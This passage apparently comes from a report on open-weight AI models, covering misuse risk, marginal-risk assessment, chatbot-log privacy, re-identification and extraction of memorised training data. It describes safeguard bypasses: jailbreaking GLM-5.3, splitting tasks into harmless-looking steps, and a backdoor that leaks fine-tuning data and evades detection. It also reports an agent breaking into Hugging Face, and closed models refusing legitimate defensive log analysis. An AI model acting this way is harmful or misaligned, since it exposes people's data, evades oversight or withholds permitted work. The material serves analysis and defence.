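Much of the strongest evidence about open models and hacking is of this second kind. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This controlled experiment supports the first premise much more than the second.

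It is hard to tell how much fraud involves open-weight models and how much involves hosted ones. The best-documented cases, such as the investment and romance scams in Cambodia that OpenAI uncovered, involved hosted models. But only companies that host models can look through their users' accounts, so these cases can't show that fraudsters prefer hosted models.

According to the companies' reports, some criminals used stolen keys or resellers to reach models with strong safeguards, although they could have downloaded an open model with none. Presumably the closed models were sufficiently better or more convenient to be worth the trouble. As open models improve and providers tighten their checks, fewer criminals will have this reason to use closed models, where providers can monitor them.

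The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks events so far are evidence against the worst fears. A few weeks before the end of October, he had written that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, yet more than a month after its weights became public there was little sign of much change. He expected security incidents to accelerate but did not expect a disaster. A burst of serious flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

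A month is a short time to look for harm, since attackers may take longer to adopt a tool and victims may not notice an attack for a while. The October disclosures don't settle the question either, because defenders also look for flaws and a published flaw doesn't show which model, if any, helped find it.

### Premise 3: compared with what?

Even a model that criminals use every day may add little harm if they would have managed just as well without it. Researchers call the harm a release adds to what would happen anyway its marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it:

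1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with which resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, covering threats from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six left out at least one step. Those six studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk, though the omissions didn't make them wrong. Finding that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous disease, for example, does not show an increase in risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

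Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without consent, because there were real victims, the new tools were easier to use than the old ones, and plausible defences seemed hard to put in place. They judged the risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low in early 2024. They knew of no criminals who had succeeded at this with open models, and defenders could use the same tools.

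The second verdict is now out of date. It was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, but AISI has since recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen in its tests. The framework is still useful here, because anyone who repeats the assessment can see which assumption failed.

Estimates of how much misuse an open model adds depend heavily on what it is compared with. In the tests by AISI and CAISI, the American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off so that testers could measure their full abilities. That is a sensible way to measure the gap in ability, but an attacker has to use the public versions. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol completed hardly any of OpenAI's advanced security requests with its usual safeguards on. An open model five months behind in ability may therefore be well ahead of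 what an unvetted user can get from a closed one.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and chose the test. Their comparison also leaves out stolen accounts and insiders, which let some people use closed models despite the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn for this reason against assuming that closed releases are safe.

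For biology, the few controlled studies have found that language models add less to what people can do with the internet than the test scores would suggest. Two studies from early 2024, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for an attack. A larger trial in the summer of 2025 randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory tasks related to producing a virus, either with leading language models or with only the internet. About 5% of the group with models and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference well within chance. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

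This is the best direct evidence that on-screen text doesn't easily give a beginner the skills of a virologist. It has two large gaps. The trial used models from mid-2025, which were far weaker than today's open ones, and its participants were beginners. Someone with training in biology may need help with only one difficult step, and a trial of beginners can't measure how much a model would help with that.

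### Premise 3: when small additions pile up

A series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each one adds little. If every release raises the risk by a proportion r above its level just before, then after n releases the risk has grown by a factor of:

(1 + r)ⁿ

If five releases each raise the risk by 3%, together they raise it by about 16% (1.03^5 ≈ 1.16). Twenty such releases would raise it by about 81%.

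If developers judge each release against the last one, total risk can gradually reach an unacceptable level without anyone having approved it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of a frog in slowly heated water. It proposes deciding first how much total risk is tolerable, then judging each release against that fixed level.

The 3% increases can be added together only if each is measured from the level left by the previous release. Suppose five companies release nearly identical models in the same month, and each compares its own with the tools available the month before. All five may correctly report 3%, but the total increase is probably still close to 3%, since a criminal gains little from a fifth copy of the same abilities. To find the total, an assessor should compare all the models together with the tools available on one fixed date.

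Comparing open models with closed ones can also hide risk, because the standard moves. Tse and colleagues recommend the strictest tests for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it, so as the frontier rises, the same level of ability qualifies for lighter treatment. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a few months behind the closed frontier, but on a fixed standard, AISI's new networks, it matches Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 came out after Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell openly. Tse and colleagues recognise the problem of accumulation and advise developers to review their thresholds periodically.

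The total risk can also fall, because the same models do less harm if companies repair their software faster or laboratories screen orders for dangerous genetic material. A 3% increase in risk from a release and a 3% reduction from better defences leave the total almost unchanged. Whether defences offset the added risk depends largely on who benefits more from the models, attackers or defenders.

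### Premise 4: do defenders gain less than attackers?

Hugging Face had to defend itself with an open model in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into its systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The Decoder identifies the attacker as OpenAI's models, acting autonomously. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company cut off the intruder and then wanted help analysing the logs.

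When Hugging Face sent the logs, which were full of real attack commands, to leading closed models, the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish studying an attack from preparing one. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 for the analysis and ran it on infrastructure it controlled, so neither the logs nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company.

This is a strong example of what defenders gain from open weights, even though Hugging Face has an interest in sharing it. Closed developers have partly addressed the problem through schemes for verified security workers. But even a two-day wait for approval is long during a break-in, so a company would have to apply before it needed help. Verification also doesn't help a defender who isn't allowed to send the data to an outside company.

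Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. The count comes from the model's developer. After a model finds a flaw, someone must still confirm it, write a repair and get users to install the repair.

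Attackers have an easier task because they need only one working flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. The Firefox experiment shows that a published repair can also reveal the flaw to an attacker with a capable model. A browser company may be able to respond by delivering updates sooner, but a hospital with old equipment that staff are afraid to restart can't do much. Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought AI would favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term.

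Defenders do have one lasting advantage. Once a company repairs a flaw, attackers can't use it against anyone who has installed the update, so they have to keep finding new ones. In the long run, making flaws easier to find could therefore leave software safer than before. The dangerous period comes before that, while attackers can find flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

The case for openness is unusually strong in computer security, because attackers and defenders need nearly the same tool. A woman whose colleague makes a sexual image of her gains nothing from having the image model herself. Better models may speed up work on vaccines against a biological attack, but a vaccine takes far longer to test and distribute than a software update. The fourth premise is therefore much easier to accept for these two harms than for computer security.

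### Premise 5: would holding the weights back help?

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best test of what a delay can achieve. Fasano and colleagues report that the selected partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. They count GLM-5.3, which came about four months after Mythos Preview, as the first such model. The number does not show how many flaws the partners had repaired by then, but it suggests that a few months can help defenders who are ready to use them.

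A delay helps only if other developers don't release something similar. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of Chinese AI and American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish capable open-weight systems. The security writer Tom Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that open models had made the debate about restricting Mythos pointless. He thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, were right to tell organisations to prepare instead.

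Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how long even a large group of developers could delay public access to more capable models by withholding their weights. In early December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese developer had kept its weights private, the best open-weight model would have been about 12 weeks further behind the frontier. This estimate is for general ability and assumes that Ergo would have been just as capable without Chinese models to learn from. The delay in cyber ability could be quite different.

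One developer's restraint usually achieves less than this, so every developer can excuse its own release by saying that a competitor is about to publish something similar. Each is right that its own release adds little, but if they all reason this way, they all release. The excuse is weakest for the developer with the strongest open model, because nobody else can supply what it withholds until a competitor catches up. Competitors could also agree to wait, and then the effect of one developer's decision would no longer be a good guide to the effect of the policy.

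Delaying a release also keeps the model from people who would have used it responsibly. If Z.ai had postponed GLM-5.2's June release by six months, Hugging Face would have had to use a weaker open model to analyse its break-in.

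## What free services and downloaded models reveal about their users

Systems that might catch a fraudster also record what other users type, and most users have nothing to do with fraud. How much they reveal depends on where the model runs and on the host's terms.

### A free chatbot in return for the transcript

Companies that run chatbots hold millions of real conversations but rarely share them, so some researchers have collected their own. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered the public free access to OpenAI's models in return for the transcripts. It worked like this:

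1. They put two chatbots on Hugging Face, one using GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Nobody needed an account.
2. Visitors first saw a screen about the collection, use, sharing and storage of their data. A second window then asked them to confirm that "my data may be published or shared". They could not reach the chatbot without accepting both.
3. The server logged each conversation, the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and some browser details, such as the preferred language.
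4. Software searched the text for names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web links in ten languages, and removed what it recognised. It also turned each IP address into a hash, a code that is always the same for the same address.
5. The researchers published the conversations with the hashes and each visitor's approximate location, down to the state or region.

The first full release of WildChat contained about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. A later version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in its later traffic, probably from automated programs.

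Anyone can use the hashes to group conversations that probably came from the same person, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledged. They thought it would not be feasible to trace a conversation back to an individual, but later research makes that look too optimistic.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar collection of a million conversations, held between April and August 2023 on the researchers' free website. Visitors could try 25 models, and most of the conversations were with Vicuna, an open-weight model. Visitors consented by accepting the terms of use, which is less explicit than WildChat's separate question about publication. However, Zheng and colleagues tried to remove every conversation that contained personal details, while WildChat's software removed only the details themselves.

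That website grew into Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In July 2025 the company, then called LMArena (2025), published another 140,000 conversations. Arena's *Privacy Policy* allows it to give prompts and other personal information to the models' developers, who may use them to improve their products. Arena says it does "not necessarily control" what the developers do with this information. Arena may also publish what users type, including personal information.

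Arena's *FAQ* says the company de-identifies everything it publishes or passes to a developer, so that nobody can link it to the user. This is hard to reconcile with the policy, unless Arena removes only the account details and leaves what users have written about themselves. Users would do better to rely on the policy, which tells them not to submit anything they wouldn't want to become public.

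### What people disclose

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied what WildChat's users had revealed. They sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one per IP address so that heavy users would not dominate. They used a commercial program to search the text for names, addresses, account numbers and other identifying details. Because such a program misses private subjects that don't identify anyone, they also had GPT-4 label each conversation by task and by sensitive topic. They checked samples by hand and found that nearly nine in ten labels were correct.

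A detection program found at least one personal detail in more than 70% of the conversations, even though WildChat's own software had already removed what it could find. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic that the program was not built to detect, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

The 70% figure exaggerates the danger somewhat. Most of the detected details were names of people and organisations, and many of these appeared in stories, where a program can't distinguish invented characters from real people. The program also mistook some computer code for web addresses. It was wrong about every string it labelled as an international bank account number, but most of these were keys to online services, which are also valuable to thieves. One string it labelled as a passport number was correctly identified.

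People often reveal personal details while doing routine work. The program found such details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. Someone who wants a letter translated has to paste in the letter, including any names in it, as the woman did when she asked for a summary of her father's cardiology letter.

WildChat's visitors may not be typical. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that some chose the site to hide what they were doing from OpenAI, which would explain some of the erotic stories and attempts to get round safeguards. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses a better sample for this purpose. People in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan were paid to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, 1.24 million messages in all. An open-weight Llama model classified 34.5% of the messages as containing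 personal information. The typical user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history.

The two rates aren't comparable, because one counts conversations and the other single messages. But the donated histories show that disclosure is also common among people using ordinary accounts. The second rate may be too low, since people with embarrassing histories had a good reason not to donate them.

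Zaman and Garimella also tested whether removing what people say about themselves makes a history anonymous. They deleted messages in which users stated details such as their age, gender or religion, then asked the Llama model to guess three facts about each of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 means no mistakes, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The first 5% of a history contained most of the clues to country and gender.

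The model mistook half of the women for men, often because they wrote about technical subjects, and it didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. It also placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country. An advertiser that relied on such guesses would learn private facts about some users and believe false things about others, without either group knowing.

### From a transcript to a name

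Identifying someone takes much more than guessing their country, and recent re-identification studies have tried to do it in two ways.

One way to identify a person from an anonymized transcript is to search the web for the events they describe. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals about their work, with direct identifiers removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took 24 of the interviews with scientists and used ordinary language models with web search to link six of them to specific published works, which in some cases identified the scientist. The models' safeguards did not prevent this, because Li could divide the task into steps that looked harmless.

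*AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and reports 43 matches (3.4%) that passed several rounds of checking. Nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, so these matches are not certain. Scientists who describe a published project are also unusually easy to find. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash reveals fewer searchable details, although mentioning an employer, a town and a rare illness in the same conversation might be enough to identify them.

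The other way is to compare anonymous text with text whose writer is known. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, imagine a user who has an account with an AI company, then switches to a service that forwards prompts to the same company without a name or IP address. The company still sees the text and can compare it with the user's old conversations.

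To simulate this, Pham and colleagues treated the first three-quarters of two collections of real prompts as known history and the last quarter as anonymous. A program turned each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. It then attributed each anonymous conversation to the user with the most similar history, if the match was close enough. The researchers set the threshold for a match so that the program wrongly matched 10% of users who had no known history.

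At that setting, the program correctly identified at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of users in a collection of programming sessions, and for about 10% of users in WildChat. Random guessing did so for no more than 5% and 1%, respectively. Programmers are easier to recognise because they keep returning to the same project, but the test included only about 30 of them, so the percentage is rough. Using software to rewrite the prompts and disguise the writer's style made little difference, because the subject matter stayed the same.

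The false matches limit what a company could do with such a tool. Suppose 10,000 people use an anonymous service, and the company has old conversations from 1,000 of them. At the WildChat rates, the tool would correctly identify about 100 of those 1,000 and misidentify about 900 of the other 9,000. These results would be useless as proof, but they might be good enough for someone who wants a list of people to watch, which would harm the people wrongly named.

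### Was the consent informed?

WildChat's users gave better consent than is usual on the internet. They had to click a button that mentioned publication, rather than only accept a page of small print, and they could have used another chatbot.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) questions how many users read the agreement or understood its implications, and reports that some still shared sensitive information. Many had come for free use of a product that normally cost money. Even users who read the agreement carefully in 2023 could hardly have foreseen that by 2026 a language model with web search would be able to try to identify the person behind a transcript. Users also had no authority to agree on behalf of the other people they wrote about.

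*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports that the latest version of WildChat leaves out some users who asked for removal. The paper's own data release respects those removals. It contains only labels and conversation reference numbers, so anyone who wants the text has to get it from the official, updated version. However, this can't delete older copies that people have already downloaded. The study also linked conversations from different IP addresses when it suspected that one person had written them, which would not be possible from the hashed addresses alone.

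The consent therefore covers publication of the text fairly well, but it is a poor basis for later attempts to identify the writer. A researcher who starts such a collection now could tell people that removing their name may not keep them anonymous.

### A free model from an unnamed company

Companies also offer free access in return for users' conversations, sometimes without the user knowing which company receives them. OpenRouter, which routes requests to inference providers, runs a "stealth" programme that lets model developers test a model anonymously before its launch.

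Ox Alpha was released free of charge on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026 and quickly became popular with programmers. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model's unnamed provider kept every prompt. A week later Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, confirmed that Ox Alpha was its GLM-5.3-Flash and published the weights (TechNode, *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights*, 2026). The model's OpenRouter listing, *Ox Alpha* (2026), states that the provider kept prompts and answers but did not use them for training.

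For that week, users could not look up the developer's privacy policy, find out which country's laws applied to the developer, or ask it to delete their data. They had to rely on OpenRouter's assurances and the contract behind them. Programmers who use such a model as a coding agent may send it large parts of their employer's code, so the risk extended beyond their own privacy.

The 14 September version of OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, dated a few weeks after the Ox Alpha trial, grants free access "in consideration for the provision of your User Content". If a model's listing mentions training, the developer receives and keeps everything the user types. OpenRouter gets a permanent licence, which the user can't revoke, to store and use the content to run and improve its service.

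Two protections limit this. The developer receives a hashed identifier instead of a name, and OpenRouter's contract forbids it to identify users. The agreement also states that the developer will not be able to identify them. Experiments by Pham and colleagues give reason to doubt this for anyone who pastes in distinctive work, so users depend mainly on the developer keeping its promise not to identify them.

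The agreement also forbids users to submit health or financial information, though probably few people who try a free model read that far. Someone who pasted the cardiologist's letter into a stealth model would be breaking this rule and would have sent the letter to a company whose name she didn't know.

Anonymous models also attract impostors, and it is hard to tell which website is genuine when nobody knows who made the model. Netcraft, a security company, found that Google's first result for Ox Alpha on 26 August was an unofficial site that passed requests on to the model. It warned that such sites can intercept what users send.

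### Training by default and the DeepSeek app

Well-known companies also often collect users' data in exchange for free access, but their terms are easier to overlook. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* compared the privacy policies of six leading American developers in 2025. All six used customers' chats to improve their models, and only some let people opt out, according to Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*. Four appeared to include children's chats. Anthropic had been more restrictive, but that autumn it began training on consumers' conversations with Claude unless they opted out.

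A default of this kind affects far more people than WildChat did. WildChat's users had to agree twice, while a Claude user who ignored the new setting would be included. An important difference is that Anthropic does not publish the conversations, but it does have to store them, and stored conversations can leak. In August 2025 researchers discovered that ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google search results because users had shared them without realising that this made them searchable. Some contained passport numbers and medical records.

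In January 2025, as DeepSeek's app was becoming popular worldwide, the security company Wiz found one of DeepSeek's databases open to anyone on the internet, without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem, but Wiz could not know whether someone else had found it first.

Regulators were already asking where the app sent people's data. At the end of that month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to immediately restrict their processing of Italian users' data. It rejected the companies' claim that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of the app in February and resumed them in April. The Korean regulator found that the app had sent the text of users'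 prompts to another company in China without their consent. In June, the Berlin data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful because it transferred users' data to China.

These orders and complaints concerned DeepSeek's own service, not its weights. An Italian hospital could still download the same model and run it on its own servers, where neither the exposed database nor the transfers to China would have affected its data. The privacy risks of "using DeepSeek" therefore depend on whether someone uses the app or runs the model on their own hardware.

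### One model, many privacy terms

Instead of using the developer's app or running a model on their own computer, people can use an inference provider, which hosts the model and sets its own rules. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence. That licence sets no conditions on what a host does with customers' prompts. At 4 bits per weight, the model's 320 billion parameters take up about 160 gigabytes, so most people who want to use it will have to choose a host.

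OpenRouter sorts the hosts it works with into three groups:

- Some have "zero data retention", which means that they don't routinely store prompts or answers after processing them.
- Some may keep prompts and answers, but only to prevent abuse.
- The rest keep them for a stated period and may also train on them.

Customers can tell OpenRouter to avoid hosts that train on prompts, with separate settings for free and paid models. Data terms can differ between two versions of a service from the same host. If OpenRouter can't establish what a host does with data, it assumes that the host keeps it and trains on it. This is a sensible rule for anyone comparing hosts without a list of their data policies.

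A host in the second group can store any request, even if nothing about it looked suspicious. The "zero" retention label also has an exception. OpenRouter announced that from 27 October 2026 it would screen all requests for child sexual abuse material and might keep what it flagged for human review. This screening is easy to defend, but it means that software examines every prompt.

Some hosts go further and make it technically difficult for themselves to read prompts. DuckDuckGo, which runs a free chat service, offers gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 through a host called Tinfoil. The models run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the hardware meant to stop even the machine's operator from looking inside. DuckDuckGo also removes the user's identity before passing on the request. Users still have to trust the design of the hardware and the software around it, but that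 requires less trust than relying on every employee of the host.

Developers of closed models can impose terms on the companies that resell those models. According to DigitalOcean's *AI Data Privacy*, anyone who uses Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 through that cloud company must accept that prompts and answers are kept for 30 days for safety reviews. A company that hosts an open-weight model faces no such demand from the model's developer. Privacy can therefore be much stronger or much weaker for an open model than for a leading closed one, depending on the host.

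### How private is a downloaded model?

Mireshghallah and colleagues recommend local models as one of the better protections for users. They are right about simple cases, such as the medical letter summarised on a laptop, where no other company is involved and no privacy policy applies. But the protection depends on how the model is set up, and it can fail in several ways.

Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine can expose it to the internet by accident. Researchers found roughly 175,000 Ollama servers on the open internet that would respond to requests from strangers. Those strangers may also be able to read earlier conversations, depending on the other software on the machine. A company that gives an exposed model access to customer files runs a serious risk of leaking them.

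Connected tools are a more common source of leaks. A model that can search the web sends its search terms to a search engine. If it looks up a drug from the father's letter along with his age and the name of his hospital, the search company receives that combination, even though the letter never leaves the laptop. Calendars, email accounts and any other online services the model uses can receive private details in the same way. Users can avoid this by switching the tools off for private documents, though this makes the assistant less useful.

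The program that runs the model may also send its maker usage statistics or crash reports, known as telemetry. These reports often contain nothing private, but a user can't assume so without checking. Disconnecting the computer from the internet is a good first test. If the model still answers, it doesn't need a connection, though the program could save its reports and send them later. A firewall that permanently blocks the program's internet access is safer. Anyone who can unlock the computer may still be able to read conversations saved on its disk.

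The model file itself may also be untrustworthy. Some older formats for weights can run code when a user opens the file, so formats that store only numbers are safer. Even those files can put a company at risk if it fine-tunes the model, as Zhexin Zhang and colleagues showed in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (2025).

Researchers have considered a dishonest publisher who trains a hidden behaviour into a model before releasing it. A company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private data, such as customers' questions, and offers the result to the public. When the publisher sends certain prompts to the service, it returns questions from the company's training data. The publisher does not need access to the company's computers or the fine-tuned weights.

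In tests on four widely used open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 training questions word for word under realistic conditions, and 94.9% under more favourable ones. An improved version of the attack evaded a method tested for detecting the hidden behaviour.

This was a laboratory demonstration, and the attack works only if the publisher can query the fine-tuned model. A hospital that lets only its own staff use the model is much less exposed than a shop that puts it on a public website. Companies can also reduce the damage by removing names and account numbers from the training data before they fine-tune. Getting weights from a reputable developer helps, provided the files are the originals and not a stranger's repackaged copy. An individual who only chats with a local model has no fine-tuning data to lose.

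### Looking for patterns without reading chats

Some hosts have begun to build systems that report only patterns, so that they can detect misuse without having staff read people's conversations. The best known is Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation and leaves out personal details. Another program turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones. A model then gives each group a title, such as "help with job applications", and the system discards groups that contain too few people. Analysts see the titles and sizes of the remaining groups instead of the transcripts.

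Summarizing many conversations together can reveal patterns that no single conversation would. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing text to manipulate search engines, although none of the conversations broke its rules when read alone. Summaries also let a company publish what people use its model for without publishing what they wrote, which would have left WildChat's users much less exposed. However, outside researchers could not check the summaries against the original text or use that text to study new questions.

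OpenAI has built a system called Private Safety Processing for business customers who don't want its staff to see their data. The system looks for patterns across related exchanges, and OpenAI's staff have no access to the customer content it keeps. OpenAI's older automated checks looked at each exchange separately, so a customer could split a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts. DuckDuckGo collects anonymous statistics about how people use its chat service and does not store their prompts.

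These systems still process everything that users type. They improve privacy by limiting what people at the company can see, and outsiders have few ways to check that those limits work. A model that writes the summaries may also leave in identifying details, especially ones other than names. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest how much can remain when software removes only the obvious statements.

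The technique can also be used against users. Pham and colleagues used embeddings and grouping to sort anonymous conversations by writer, and scored about 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as random groups. Clio groups summaries by subject instead, but a company that holds the conversations and the embeddings could do either, so users have to rely on the company's rules about which it does.

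The minimum group size that protects individuals also hides the rarest and most dangerous cases. If a system showed only groups of at least 1,000 people, nine people who asked for help with a biological weapon would not appear as a group of their own. A lower minimum would make them visible but would also make it easier to recognise an innocent person with an unusual illness. To stop a particular user, the company also has to trace the pattern back to an account, and a person or a program then has to examine what that user wrote.

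## Privacy of people whose data is in the model or in other people's prompts

Users have some control over their own privacy because they can pick a host, change a setting or run a model offline. But the people whose details they type into prompts often don't know it, and neither do most people whose blog posts, emails or medical records have become training data.

### Who is responsible for whose data

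The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Which organisation is the controller depends on how the data reached the model.

A developer that collects web pages and trains a model on them is normally the controller. The roles are less clear when one company gathers the data and another uses it. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators work together, published draft guidance, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which leaves the roles to case-by-case analysis. Under the draft, a developer may not have to inform each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, so many people will never learn that their data was collected.

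A business that builds a product on the finished model has duties of its own. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators should consider whether the business checked that the developer had trained the model lawfully. The check should be more thorough where the product poses greater risks. This is hard to do for a company using a model such as Inkling, whose developer describes the training data in a few vague phrases.

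Suppose a clinic fine-tunes an open-weight model on its patients' letters and publishes the new weights. The clinic is the data controller because it chose to use the letters, and the model's original developer had no part in that decision. If the new weights can reproduce a letter, the clinic has in effect given patient data to everyone who downloads them.

The GDPR doesn't apply to what individuals do for purely personal purposes, so a woman who pastes her father's cardiology letter into a prompt probably doesn't breach it. A company that stores the letter on its servers still has obligations towards the father, even though he has no account with it and no reason to ask whether it holds his data. If the cardiologist's secretary pasted in the letter at work, the hospital would normally be responsible too. If the company trains on its users' prompts, the father's diagnosis may end up in its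 next model. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* warns that models can later reproduce text that users typed in.

Pesch (2025), a law professor, points out that a prompt about a person can also lead a model to invent false information about them, even if they do not appear in the training data. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Meyerdierks and Jansen) describes a complaint that the privacy group noyb filed against OpenAI in March 2025. ChatGPT had invented a story that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children, and the story included his full name and details resembling his real life. The Irish regulator is now handling the complaint. If someone had produced the same story with a downloaded model, there would have been no company operating the service for him to complain about.

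### How a model gives back its training data

Training is meant to teach a model general patterns, but the model also memorises some passages, meaning that its weights store them closely enough for it to reproduce them. Extraction means getting a memorised passage out of the model, usually by giving it the words that came before the passage and letting it continue.

Models normally pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt may produce the passage once and something else the next time. If the model produces the passage with probability p in one attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is:

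1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a particular passage, the chance of getting it at least once is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and about 95% after 3,000. Someone who can keep trying may therefore obtain a passage that the model almost never produces, although they may not recognise it among thousands of wrong answers.

A company that hosts a model can limit the number of attempts to extract personal data, notice thousands of nearly identical prompts, or block answers that contain phone numbers. Someone who has the weights can run such attempts all night without anyone else knowing.

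They can also calculate p without making any attempts, by multiplying together the model's probabilities for each token of the passage. For a passage of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This takes a single pass through the model. Many hosted services return only text, or probabilities for just a few tokens.

The calculation requires the passage, so it can confirm a suspicion but can't by itself reveal something unknown. When there are few possible answers, though, a program can try them all. Someone who wants a person's date of birth could calculate p for every day in the past 80 years, about 29,000 dates, and see which has the highest p. That date might just be one that models tend to produce, so it would be a lead and not proof. People can also use the method to check whether a model has memorised their own records, without sending those records to anyone.

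### What happened with books

The most careful measurements concern books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half the books at random and the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

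For each book, a program took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the exact next 50. The program repeated this every ten characters through the whole book. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. To check for false positives, they ran the same test on books published after Meta had collected the data for its Llama models. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

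Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the great exception. On average it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages from Books3, but that figure hides enormous differences:

- Extractable passages covered about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book and effectively all of Orwell's *1984*.
- For 43% of *Harry Potter*, the model would produce the right words at least every second time.
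- For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, coverage stayed below 0.4%.

The researchers then gave the model only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and repeatedly fed its output back in, adding a chapter heading whenever it stopped. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book.

These results don't transfer directly to personal data. Repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation, and famous books are copied and quoted across the internet, while a private person's phone number may appear on only one page. The study does show that weights can contain long passages of text, and that a model with the low average reproduction rates developers cite can still have memorised particular items completely. A regulator couldn't tell from a reproduction rate of 0.6% of the training data whether a model reproduces the address of a woman hiding from a violent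 ex-husband.

Shorter strings are also more likely to come out in full. If each token had a probability of 90%, a ten-token phone number would come out in about 35% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for the 50-token passage. But a model is also more likely to produce a short string by chance, so its appearance is weaker evidence that the model memorised it.

### What happened with email addresses

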